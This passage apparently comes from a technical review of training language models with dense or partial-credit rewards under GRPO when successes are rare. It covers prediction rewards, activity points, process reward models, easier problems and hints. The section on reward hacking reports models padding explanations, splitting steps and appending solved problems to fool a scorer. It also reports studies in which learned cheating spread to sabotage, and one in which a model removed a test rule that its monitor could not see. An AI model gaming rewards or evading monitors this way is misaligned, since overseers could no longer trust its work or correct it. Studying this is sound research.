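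- **Improvements in prediction only.** This reward paid for increases in the prediction score and charged nothing for decreases. Wang predicted that it would be safe because the variation would vanish once the model had mastered prediction. But accuracy stalled at 92%, the reward kept varying, and success ended at 28.1%.
- **Recall of earlier observations.** Recall improved slowly and the reward kept varying, so the rule warned of harm. Yet on the 140-game test, success was 44.3%, almost exactly the average of the three baselines.

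The second result led Wang to change the rule. The original rule depended only on whether the variation would eventually vanish, while the new one covers the whole period in which the reward dominates. The new rule fits the second result partly because Wang wrote it to do so. The rewards for improvement and recall also meet both conditions for a complete collapse, but neither caused one, so the conditions are not sufficient. They are also hard to check, because a trainer would have to record how much each reward contributes to the variation within a group, which Wang did not do in these runs.

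A simpler alarm uses three signs: the model's choices have become less random, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and games last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang set the thresholds using four collapsed runs and tested the alarm on fourteen others. It caught all three collapses 13 to 73 updates in advance, with one false alarm among the eleven healthy runs. That is a useful result for this game, but long games and near-perfect predictions are symptoms specific to the dark room, so a model that collapses by shortening its answers, as Yu's did, would not trigger the alarm.

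### Training on predictions without rewarding them

A trainer can also teach prediction through an auxiliary loss, a supervised update added to the GRPO update. It trains the model, token by token, to write the prediction that matches the observation that followed. This update has its own weight (β = 0.1 in these runs) and is not used to compute the group's mean or standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation cannot enlarge it.

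On the 4B model, the auxiliary loss raised success considerably. But when Wang replaced the correct predictions with meaningless ones, they worked at least as well. The table shows results on the 140-game test, and each column uses a single random seed.

| Targets for the extra update | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 42.9% | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% | 57.9% | 52.1% |
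| Correct predictions, shuffled | 81.4% | 67.9% | not tested |
| Random words in the prediction format | 87.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Random words without the format | 67.9% | not tested | not tested |

Training twice on each batch without targets gave 48.6%, so extra computation does not explain the gain. Adding random noise of a similar size to the updates did not help either. Wang concludes that the update, whatever its content, acts as a regularizer that keeps training stable. The experiments support the claim that the content did not need to be correct here, but they do not show how training on random words improves play.

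The gain is also less reliable than it appears in the first column. On a separate set of unseen games, the average benefit of correct predictions shrank from 15.4 to 7.9 percentage points. On WebShop, one run scored 63.0% and another 46.0%, while the baseline scored 60.0%.

The method became unstable at 8B. Two of three runs with correct predictions ended at zero, one of them after reaching 71.9%. The third reached 85.0% on the 140-game test, compared with 45.0% for the baseline. A run with shuffled predictions scored 79.3%. Halving the weight in one of the failed configurations gave 65.1% in the training checks.

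Wang suspects that correct predictions at full weight are the risky combination. The evidence for this is weak, because if every run with the prediction reward had a two-in-three chance of collapsing, the shuffled and half-weight runs would still both survive one time in nine. The warning criterion also doesn't cover these collapses, because the prediction signal never passed through GRPO's division.

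### Why did similar rewards work elsewhere?

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) used a prediction reward on the same game and got better results. Its method, RWML, first trains the model to predict what follows a recorded action, then trains it on task success as usual. In the prediction stage, the model earns 1 if its description is close enough in meaning to the real observation and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 13.0% to 32.6% after the prediction stage alone. With both stages it reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for task training alone. These figures are averages over three runs.

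RWML also uses GRPO with division by the standard deviation, so the division is not always dangerous. Wang points out that RWML rewards prediction accuracy rather than the change in accuracy. A more important difference may be that RWML's prediction stage uses recorded actions. The model does not choose where to go, so it cannot make its predictions easier by staying in one place. The prediction reward also never competes with the task reward in the same group.

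In RWML, rewarding only correct formatting, with the same data and training budget, led to just 15.1% success. This seems to contradict the finding that the content of the predictions doesn't matter, but the two controls are not equivalent. A format reward stops producing updates once the model has learned the format, while Wang's meaningless targets kept producing them.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It shuffled the prediction scores within each group, the stricter control that Gwak and Ritter describe. Shuffling lowered success on ALFWorld in both settings tested. In one, success fell by 8.87% when the scores came from real observations and by 2.82% when they came from mismatched ones, so the link between a prediction and its score mattered even when the target was wrong. Better prediction did not reliably go with better play.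 In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026), targets chosen for their relevance to the agent's next decision beat plain next-observation targets by up to 6.3 percentage points, which also suggests that the target's content can matter.

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mixed prediction rewards with task rewards. It trained a 3B vision-language model to describe its current surroundings and predict what would come next, and a second model judged its accuracy. Together with a new way of assigning credit to each turn, this reward raised the average score on five kinds of task from 0.76 to 0.82. The dark-room study lists how VAGEN calculated advantages as unreported, but the VAGEN paper describes PPO with a learned critic. That is consistent with the dark-room study's own PPO run, where the prediction reward also didn't ruin training. Even so, some of VAGEN's agents learned to write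 generic descriptions that satisfied the judge without showing much understanding of the scene.

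## What do models learn when the extra reward is easier to earn than success?

The dark-room agents stopped completing tasks almost entirely, so the failure was visible in their success rate. An extra reward can also fail without lowering the success rate. The model finds an easy way to raise its score, and GRPO can now learn from groups where every attempt fails, because those attempts earn different rewards. The success rate stays flat, but a chart of total reward can look like progress.

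This pattern predates language models. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and did not finish the race.

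### Which numbers reveal the problem?

If the reward is the binary mark plus λ times a score s, the average reward on a problem is p + λ · mean(s), where p is the success rate. Suppose p stays at 1%, λ is 0.1, and training raises the average score from 0.3 to 0.8. The average reward then rises from 0.04 to 0.09, although the model succeeds no more often. Nearly every group now has some variance in reward, but still only 7.7% of groups of eight contain a correct attempt. The lack of progress is therefore visible in the share of groups with a correct attempt, but not in the share with any variance.

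It is usually hard to measure how far a score has drifted from the real goal, because no exact measure of the goal exists. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task with an exact measure. A small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model explains the decision by citing the features behind it. Another program identifies exactly which features mattered, so the researchers could compute the true quality of every explanation while training the model on a flawed score.

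One flawed score measured whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so citing extra features never lowered it. A 4B model trained on this score for 150 updates reached 0.940 on new examples, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs trained on true quality reached 0.838 and 0.905.

The model had learned to pad its explanations. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and one explanation cited eight features when only three decided the outcome. Because the responses also became slightly shorter, only a count of the cited features revealed the padding.

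The direction of this result is better established than its size. In ten further runs with other settings, training on the flawed score always gave lower true quality than training on the exact score. But the difference was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and in three runs it was within two standard errors of zero.

### Points for activity in software repair

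*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes six attempts to train a 14B model to fix real software bugs. The model worked on about 280 problems from SWE-bench by issuing commands in a sealed environment without internet access. At first it earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Ordinary GRPO with the binary reward | Collapsed in about 30 steps; responses shrank to about four tokens |
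| SW2 | Added a KL penalty and Clip-Cov, which limits the updates that most reduce randomness | Survived |
| SW3 | Strengthened both and changed the learning rate | Stayed stable, but reward fell |
| SW4 | Added points for activity and averaged the loss differently | First stable reward signal, but overfitted early |
| SW5 | Used more problems and a constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18 to 22 |
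| SW6 | Lowered the learning rate over time and strengthened the safeguards again | Stayed stable to step 146 without learning to fix more bugs |

From SW4 onwards, the model also earned points for actions such as running commands, editing files, running tests and producing a diff (a list of code changes). These points eliminated the groups in which every attempt scored zero. Yet by the end of SW6, only about 5% of attempts passed any test. The average reward was about 0.181, slightly below the 0.196 at step 16. The highest was about 0.37, on the same problems as before.

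On these figures, nearly all the reward came from activity. Even if every attempt that passed a test had earned the maximum of 0.37, those attempts would have supplied only about a tenth of the average reward. GRPO was therefore mostly comparing failed attempts by how much activity they contained.

Verma concludes that "Shaping isn't the enemy, misaligned shaping is." By Verma's account, the points supplied the missing variance but rewarded activity instead of repair, so the model made more edits and ran more tests without solving more bugs. Verma ranks the rarity of passing attempts as the most serious cause of the failure, followed by the misaligned points and the model's limited ability to reason about whole projects.

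The figures support only part of this account. They show that the activity points kept training going, but the model didn't learn to fix bugs. If it had learned to collect those points, its average reward should have risen over time, yet it fell slightly. The runs don't isolate the effect of the points either, because SW4 also changed how the loss was averaged. A 14B model might have failed on these problems even with well-chosen partial credit.

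A question-answering search agent from the same book is a clearer case of a model trading success for easier points. Its reward added the F1 score of its answer to points for using the retrieved evidence and for avoiding costly or repeated searches. Total reward held at about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Gains on the extra terms had offset the decline.

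Verma fixed this by making the extra points depend on the answer:

R = F1 + F1 · sigmoid(F1) · (extra points)

The sigmoid of x is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A completely wrong answer has an F1 of 0 and gets no extra points, an answer with an F1 of 0.2 gets 11% of them, and a perfect answer gets 73%. But if every answer in a group has an F1 of 0, the group again gives no signal.

For tasks the model rarely completes, Verma recommends keeping small rewards for valid commands and safe behavior, and adding points for progress only when a program confirms it. For example, an agent filling in a web form would earn points when a field contains the correct value, but not for clicking on the field.

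### Answers, sequences and sorting

Partial credit is easier to study on problems with a known procedure and only one correct solution. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) uses two such tasks. In activity scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time, then goes down the list and takes each one that doesn't overlap with the last one taken. In the longest increasing subsequence task, the model must pick out the longest series of rising numbers from a list without changing their order.

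Consider these five activities:

| Activity | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:30 | 10:00 |
| 2 | 09:30 | 11:00 |
| 3 | 10:30 | 12:00 |
| 4 | 11:30 | 13:00 |
| 5 | 08:00 | 09:00 |

The best schedule is 5, 2, 4. The four main rewards treat an attempt as follows:

- The answer-only reward is 1 if the model says that three activities fit, whichever ones it lists.
- The exact-sequence reward is 1 only for the list 5, 2, 4.
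- The matching-prefix reward is the share of the correct list that the attempt gets right before its first mistake, minus 0.1 if the list has the wrong length. It can't fall below zero.
- The sorting reward is 1 if the model lists all the activities in order of finishing time (5, 1, 2, 3, 4), even if it never produces a schedule.

Prefix credit can give the worse of two attempts a higher reward. The list 5, 2, 3 earns 0.67 even though activities 2 and 3 overlap. The list 2, 4 is a valid schedule with two of the three correct activities, but it earns nothing because its first entry is wrong. The first credit is also the easiest to earn, since the correct schedule always begins with the activity that finishes earliest.

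Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of eight attempts for 120 updates, then tested it on problems of different lengths from those in training. The table shows how often the most common result among 256 attempts was correct. (The paper's wording suggests, without saying so outright, that the answer-only figures for the subsequence task belong to that reward.)

| Reward | Scheduling: answer | Scheduling: sequence | Subsequence: answer | Subsequence: sequence |
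|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 68% | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| Exact sequence | 74% | 72% | 63% | 42% |
| Matching prefix | 75% | 71% | 70% | 40% |
| Sorting | near 0% | near 0% | not applicable | not applicable |

Before training, accuracy on the scheduling task was 24% for the answer and 0.4% for the sequence, so even the answer-only reward improved the schedules. On the subsequence task, the same reward led the model, within a few updates, to stop writing out its reasoning and just state a number. It often got the length right without being able to identify the sequence, which suggests it had learned a shortcut. Adding a small bonus for the reasoning format kept responses longer, but sequence accuracy stayed low.

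Prefix credit did little harm here. Compared with the exact-sequence reward, it raised answer accuracy on the subsequence task by seven points and lowered sequence accuracy by two. The model may have become better at guessing the length. But the exact-sequence reward also worked well, so the model must sometimes have produced complete solutions during training. This means the experiment does not test prefix credit on problems where every attempt fails.

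The sorting reward caused a collapse because the model began giving the sorted list as its final schedule. When Alam and Rastogi combined the answer, sequence and sorting rewards with equal weights, accuracy returned to about the level reached with the sequence reward alone, but sorting did not improve. Adding a correctness reward that the model sometimes earns can therefore prevent the collapse that a reward for a correct first step can cause on its own.

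In a group where every attempt fails, the sorting reward would effectively be the only training signal. Training on it alone for a short time can do lasting damage. When the trainer used only the sorting reward for 10 updates and then switched to the answer-only reward, the model recovered. After 20 updates it had great difficulty recovering, and after 30 its answers did not improve even on the training problems. By then it probably gave too few correct answers for the answer-only reward to reinforce.

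The successful models often began their responses with a supposedly sorted list, as in the standard scheduling method, but with the exact-sequence reward only 2.0% of those lists were in the right order. Alam and Rastogi conclude that the final schedule does not depend on the written sorting step, which seems right. But the 72% sequence accuracy need not come from guessing. The model could find the next activity by scanning the original table, and it succeeded on problems of lengths it had not practised.

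For the subsequence task, features of the input, such as its length and how often the numbers rise, also explained 74 to 87% of the variation in the trained models' numeric answers, compared with none for the untrained model. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because some features came from patience sorting, an algorithm that solves the task exactly. A model that solved every problem properly could therefore have predictable answers too.

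### Can a learned model score the steps?

A process reward model (PRM) estimates the probability that each step of a solution is correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of that probability as one possible reward for a step. It also warns that if a PRM favors steps that merely look plausible, the model trained with it may become more convincing and less reliable.

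A model can also exploit how step rewards are combined. Each reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so extra steps cannot raise the total if the trainer sums the rewards. If the trainer averages them, the model can raise the average by adding easy steps.

DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but decided against them. It reported that general reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps and that judging those steps is hard to automate. It also found that a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and that retraining the scorer in response complicates training.

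*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with a PRM that writes out its checks and was trained without known answers. A 32B model checked each step of many solutions 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether the step was correct. A 14B model then learned from these labels to explain its judgment of each step and give a final verdict.

With this verdict as the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from a program that checked its answers. The model trained on the verdict scored higher on all six tests, but by only one problem on each AIME. Random rewards produced no improvement, so training on an arbitrary signal does not explain the gain.

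This result does not solve the problem of all-failed groups. The reward was the final yes-or-no verdict, so it gave every rejected attempt the same zero. When the researchers added partial credit for the steps, the model exploited it. One version of the reward was

R = 0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · (final verdict)

A rejected solution with three correct steps and two wrong ones earns a reward of 0.24. If the model splits each correct step into four, 12 of the 14 steps are correct and the solution earns 0.34 for the same work. The model learned to split steps this way, and training with this reward produced the lowest accuracy of the versions tested.

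Another version divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. When the format was unrestricted, it also learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The PRM scored the appended problem instead and gave it a perfect score, while test accuracy fell to near zero. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it prevented this.

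The best version used step judgments more cautiously. It skipped updates that would reinforce wrong steps in accepted solutions or discourage correct steps in rejected ones, and it penalized excess steps. It averaged 44.0% on three of the tests, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. But if the PRM rejects every attempt in a group, the advantages are already zero, so this version has no updates to select from.

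Learned scorers can therefore work as rewards in mathematics when format rules block the obvious ways to exploit them. The case for using their step scores to rank failed attempts is much weaker. *RewardFlow* (2026) adds that a fixed step scorer can become misaligned as the policy changes, so a scorer that ranks failed attempts well early in training may not do so later.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behavior?

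Reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the intended task, is more worrying because it can spread beyond the task where the model learned it. In 2024, Anthropic studied in a controlled setting how milder ways of gaming a task could develop into more serious misconduct. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that links reward hacking to deception, sabotage of research, help with harmful activities and autonomous cyberattacks.

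In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users in other tests. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated but did not develop the wider misbehavior.

Models trained on some kinds of cheating differ in how often they go on to use other kinds. The research group EleutherAI trained two models on examples of coding exploits and tested them on 13 kinds that were not in the training data. Both found about 35% of the exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

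These findings apply only loosely to ordinary partial credit. The models in these studies learned to cheat on a test, whereas a model that earns points for running tests is doing something the trainer chose to reward. The effect of permission in the Anthropic study suggests that this difference matters. None of these studies tested whether harmless-looking partial credit makes a model deceptive.

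The model is more likely to learn a useless habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model trained on activity points might make pointless edits in other projects. That would make it less reliable, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to seek reward by any available means.

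The risk grows when the easiest way to raise the score is to mislead the scorer. Appending a solved problem to fool a process reward model (PRM) is much closer to cheating than running too many tests, though both can result from rewards meant to give partial credit.

Penalizing the visible form of a trick may also just lead the model to use another form. In one of Ward and colleagues' experiments, a very small model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 each time it used one of four filler words, even if its answer was wrong. The model learned to use filler words often, and when a monitor penalized all of them except "indeed", it switched to "indeed".

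The same thing happened with Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles, where the model wrote both a solution and the code that tested it. A penalty stopped the model from replacing the test with one that always passes. In about 26% of attempts, the model instead removed a rule from the test, and the monitor could not detect this change.

Ward and colleagues had more success with a method that leaves the reward unchanged. It adds two sets of parameters to the model, and attempts flagged as cheating update only one of them. Removing that set after training reduced cheating on the puzzles to nearly zero. The method still needs a monitor that can recognize some of the unwanted behavior.

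### Practical checks

A trainer should log each reward term separately, along with the checker's result and the full response. Verma also recommends recording tool calls, parsing errors and the version of the reward code, so that the trainer can rescore old attempts after changing the reward. For GRPO, the most useful figure is how much each term varies within a group. Calculating this separately for groups where every attempt failed shows what the model is learning from them.

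The trainer also needs to track true success on problems outside the training set, which takes a large test when success is rare. With one attempt at each of 500 problems and a success rate of 5%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a rise to 6% could easily be chance. Results also vary between training runs. Verma calculates that if they typically vary by five points, reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about 99 runs of each method.

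The measure of success must not reward the same shortcut. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access policies, where citing nearly every feature happened to give a good combined score. The model that had learned to pad its explanations scored highest, but the share of its cited features that mattered was tied for the lowest. Measuring that share separately revealed the padding.

Reading the failed attempts that earn the most extra reward can reveal shortcuts that existing metrics don't detect. In software repair, these attempts should have found the right part of the code or fixed part of the bug. If they mostly contain repeated test runs and irrelevant edits, the model is being rewarded for activity rather than progress. This check is worth repeating during training, because the top-scoring failures may be real near misses early on but shortcuts later.

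A trainer can also test the score before training. Arunkumar and colleagues prepared pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often each scorer rated the worse one higher, counting ties as half. The rate was 21% for the score that led to padding and 9% for a language-model judge tested on a similar set. Training with that judge did no measurable harm. If the score will be used on groups where every attempt failed, each test pair should also consist of two failed attempts.

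## What works on problems the model never solves?

Most experiments with dense rewards so far have used problems that the model sometimes solved, although dense rewards seem best suited to problems it never solves. Prakash and Buvanesh used a task that the model never solved at the start. Three methods that changed the reward or the training objective, including one kind of dense reward, all failed, but adding easier versions of the task to the training set worked.

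### A graph with ten branches

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on star-shaped graphs, each given as a list of connected nodes. In the hard version, ten branches of ten nodes each leave a central node. The model has to write out the path from the center to the end of one particular branch, and earns 1 for the exact path and 0 for anything else. A model that could follow a branch without mistakes and chose one at random would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, so it probably could not follow a branch reliably.

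The researchers compared four ways of training it:

- Dr. GRPO, with the binary reward
- VinePPO, which scores each step by how much it changes the model's own chance of success
- progress rewards, which measure the same change with a separate prover
- best-of-N training, which aims for at least one success among N attempts and so encourages varied responses

All four methods stayed at a zero success rate, even though VinePPO and progress rewards trained for about five times as long as the others. All four learned the task on a small graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures.

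### Why the step scores gave no help

In this study, VinePPO and progress rewards both estimated the chance of success before and after each step by having a model complete the solution several times. If no completion succeeds, the estimates before and after a step are both zero, and so is the step's score. *RewardFlow* has the same limit because it works backwards from successful attempts, and it gives every step a score of zero when a group of attempts contains no successes.

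Prakash and Buvanesh then tried provers that could solve the task. One, trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, solved about 65% of the hard graphs. Another, trained on both sizes, solved about 85%. About 50% of the step scores were no longer zero with the first prover, and about 60% with the second, but the model being trained still never solved a hard graph. Its responses often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

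The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. The provers may also have been too strong. Each had four tries at a completion, and if a single try succeeds 65% of the time, four tries could succeed up to 98.5% of the time. Setlur and colleagues had warned that very strong provers give little useful signal.

Some of the non-zero scores could also have been noise. Suppose a step leaves the true chance of success at 50%. With three completions before the step and three after it, as in the VinePPO runs, the two estimated rates still differ 69% of the time.

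Best-of-N training failed for another reason. When nearly every attempt fails, it gives failures very large negative weights, and the responses again filled with repeated characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

These results don't cover dense rewards that work without any successes. Prakash and Buvanesh did not test a reward for similarity to the correct path, which would have separated the attempts as soon as one entered the right branch. *Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026) uses a reward of this general kind to train a model that explores graphs. A wrong answer earns 0.3 if the model used valid commands and uncovered at least one new node, 0.2 if it only used valid commands, and 0.1 if it broke the command format but still gave an answer. These scores can rank some failures above others, but they measure activity more than progress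 towards the right answer.

### Adding easier problems

Changing the training data worked, without any change to the training rule. Prakash and Buvanesh filled half of the training set with graphs that had five branches of five nodes, and the model learned to solve the hard graphs with Dr. GRPO and the binary reward. The model got its first successes on the smaller graphs, which required the same procedure as the hard ones of following a branch to its end, going back, and trying the next. The 65% prover had never trained on a hard graph, so its performance shows how much of this skill carried over.

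Two other easy sets failed. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches. With five branches of two nodes, it could find the answer with a single lookup and never learned to go back. In both cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easy half of the training set. Easier problems therefore help only if they require the skill that the hard problems need. A trainer may not have to know in advance which easy problems require it, because mixing all three easy sets with the hard graphs also worked.

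That result comes from one artificial task and one small model, and in mathematics the same remedy made results worse. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. They trained the model on these problems alone or together with easier ones. The table shows success on the hard problems. Its last two columns show training that also used partial solutions, which the next part explains.

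| Training problems | One attempt | Any of 16 attempts | One attempt, with partial solutions | Any of 16, with partial solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | not applicable | not applicable |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Adding 1,000 easy problems cut single-attempt success on the hard ones from 13.6% to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already produce reward, with little progress on the rest. A mixed batch also contains fewer attempts at hard problems, which could explain part of the drop. The easy problems did raise accuracy on AIME 2025, from 49.6% to 61.9%.

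The starting model could solve many of these hard problems, but only rarely. It succeeded on 0.6% of fresh attempts, and ordinary training on the hard problems alone raised that to 13.6%. At the starting rate, up to about 11 of the 256 groups of eight attempts would contain a success in each pass through the data, which is enough to begin learning. Easier problems therefore compete with a signal the hard problems already provide, whereas in the graph task they supplied the only signal.

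The two studies also differ in how closely the easy and hard problems are related. The graph problems all require the same procedure, while two competition problems may have little in common. When Qu and colleagues trained on one hard problem and one easy problem, the easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one if the two were unrelated, and interfered less if they were closely related.

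### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE, uses a known solution to bring the model within reach of success:

1. The trainer takes openings of different lengths from a human-written solution and finds the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once.
2. If no opening works, the trainer picks a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.
3. Each hard problem enters the training set twice, once alone and once with the opening and an instruction to continue from it.
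4. GRPO trains on both versions with the binary reward. Only the model's own continuation counts as its attempt, so it does not learn to copy the opening.

Partial solutions raised the share of hard problems solved in any of 16 attempts from 32.9% to 42.5%, but raised single-attempt success by only two percentage points. They helped most when the training set also included 1,000 easy problems, with single-attempt success of 14.0%, compared with 2.2% without them. On the HMMT 2025 competition, training on the hard problems gave 37.8% with partial solutions and 31.0% without them.

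Qu and colleagues argue that practice with an opening also helps the model without one because the model often restates the opening in its own words, and so practises reasoning that it could also reach by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the opening. It then did better when it had the opening and worse when it didn't, as their explanation predicts.

Supervised training on the complete human solutions did much worse, with 2.0% success on the hard problems. In an earlier blog version of their study, Prakash and Buvanesh found that supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts did help on the graph task. The style of the solutions may explain the difference, since human solutions often leave out the trial and error that a language model relies on.

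### Hints and smaller problems

A hint can also be a simpler problem that uses some of the same reasoning, which is less direct than giving the opening of a solution. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such hints on 98 mathematics problems that the model gpt-oss-120b had failed in all eight attempts. With a simpler problem and its worked solution in each prompt, the model solved 78 of the 98 problems at least once, and its average accuracy was 46.9%.

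The starting accuracy was 0% partly because of how the problems were selected, but selection cannot explain the rise to almost half. The model evidently had most of the skills it needed but lacked a way to start on the problem.

A trainer can also break a hard problem into parts and train the model on those. Xi, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with TD-Grokking, which keeps splitting a problem until the model can solve some of the parts. Each part stands alone and has an answer that a program can check, so the solvable parts provide ordinary binary rewards. SCOPE-RL instead puts its sub-questions into the prompt of the original problem. On mathematical and medical tasks, TD-Grokking outperformed GRPO and the other methods it was compared with, and it reached 90.2% on MATH-500.

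Lu and colleagues build new problems from the pieces of a hard one. A teacher model splits the hard problem, writes harder variants of the smallest pieces, and combines them into new problems that need the same reasoning as the original. The trainer keeps a new problem only if the target model solves it in one to seven of eight attempts and at least one correct response is within the length limit.

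Training on these problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average on eight mathematics tests from 61.2% to 69.8%. In a controlled comparison, the model reached 69.2% after training on these problems, 65.3% after training on the original problems, and 63.9% after training on variants that a teacher wrote without splitting anything. The model could already sometimes solve some of the original problems in that comparison. The gains are in general test scores, so they don't show how many of the unsolved problems became solvable.

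Partial solutions, hints and splitting all bring in knowledge that the model's own attempts do not contain. Like similarity rewards, they usually need a reference solution or a stronger model. But they use it to change where the model starts or what it trains on, and the reward still depends only on correctness, so an answer gets no reward for merely resembling the reference.

### More attempts, or different problems

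Other methods rely only on the model's own attempts and the checker. Before using any of them, a trainer should make sure the length limit is high enough for the model to finish, because a response that reaches the limit counts as a failure even if it was on the right track. Lu and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens on a set of problems that excluded most of the easy ones, and the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b failed in every attempt dropped from 33.1% to 10.6%.

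Sampling more attempts per problem finds successes that the model already produces occasionally. He and colleagues found diminishing returns, with the best balance of compute and benefit at six to eight attempts per problem. Zhang and colleagues allocate extra attempts more selectively. They start with eight per problem, then add two at a time on problems with no success, stopping at the first success or when the budget runs out. This raised the proportion of problems with at least one success by 26%. Neither approach helps with problems that the model can't solve in a practical number of attempts.

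Qu and colleagues tried three ways to make the model explore more widely: a bonus for randomness, looser clipping, and a reward for solving a problem at least once in several attempts. None made noticeably more hard problems solvable than ordinary training did. The first two made the model's choices increasingly random, until its exploration was almost aimless.

DAPO's filter replaces uniform groups, in which every attempt receives the same reward, with new ones. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) describes another method, GRESO, which avoids some of that sampling by skipping problems whose recent rewards suggest another uniform group. Neither method adds information about the problems it leaves out.

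Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how one accounts for compute. He and colleagues trained a 7B model with GRPO that scored 65.0% on MATH-500. The score rose to 67.1% when they dropped uniform groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward, and to 68.3% when they also replaced those groups, which took almost twice as much sampling.

In *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B-Base reached 83.0% on MATH-500 with GRPO, but only 68.2% with DAPO's filter and the same number of attempts, because the filter discarded so many groups that the model received fewer updates. With three to five times as many attempts, the model reached 85.0% with the filter.

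### Penalizing every failure

A trainer can compute advantages for an all-failed group as if it contained a success, instead of discarding the group. *NGRPO* (2025) does this by including an imagined attempt with the maximum reward in the group's mean and standard deviation. With eight real failures and one imagined success, the mean is 1/9, the standard deviation is about 0.31, and every real attempt gets an advantage of −0.35. This is close to the −0.38 that each failure gets when one of eight attempts succeeds. But the imagined success has no text, so the model can't learn from it as it would from a real one.

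AVSPO, a method from He and colleagues, adds several imagined rewards between 0 and 0.1 to each uniform group, and adds more when more groups in the batch are uniform. If 9 of 16 groups are uniform and each has eight attempts, AVSPO adds six rewards to each uniform group, and every attempt in an all-failed group gets an advantage of −0.73. The low maximum of 0.1 does not make the update small, because it cancels out of the advantage, as λ does.

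The researchers credit much of AVSPO's success to spreading the imagined rewards evenly. With a 1.5B model, even spacing gave 67.2% on MATH-500 and random values gave 62.1%. In an all-failed group, however, the imagined rewards affect only one number, the advantage that all the attempts share. Spacing can therefore change the strength of the penalty but not which failures the model learns to avoid most. (AVSPO also changes groups in which every attempt succeeds, so these scores do not isolate the effect on failures.)

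AVSPO's lead over GRPO also looks less impressive because both methods made the same 1.5B model worse on GSM8K. Its accuracy was 80.2% before training, 49.8% after GRPO and 59.3% after AVSPO. Some of AVSPO's advantage may therefore come from limiting the damage done by this training setup.

Le and colleagues vary the penalty within each response. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses the entropy H_t of each token, which is high when the model was unsure what to write next. In an all-failed group, the advantage of token t is

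A_t = −α · (max H − H_t)

Here max H is the highest token entropy in the response and α scales the penalty. With α = 0.1 and entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0, the advantages are −0.19, −0.15 and 0. The penalty is largest for the tokens the model was most certain about. Uncertain tokens often mark a choice between lines of reasoning, and the smaller penalty lets the model try those choices again.

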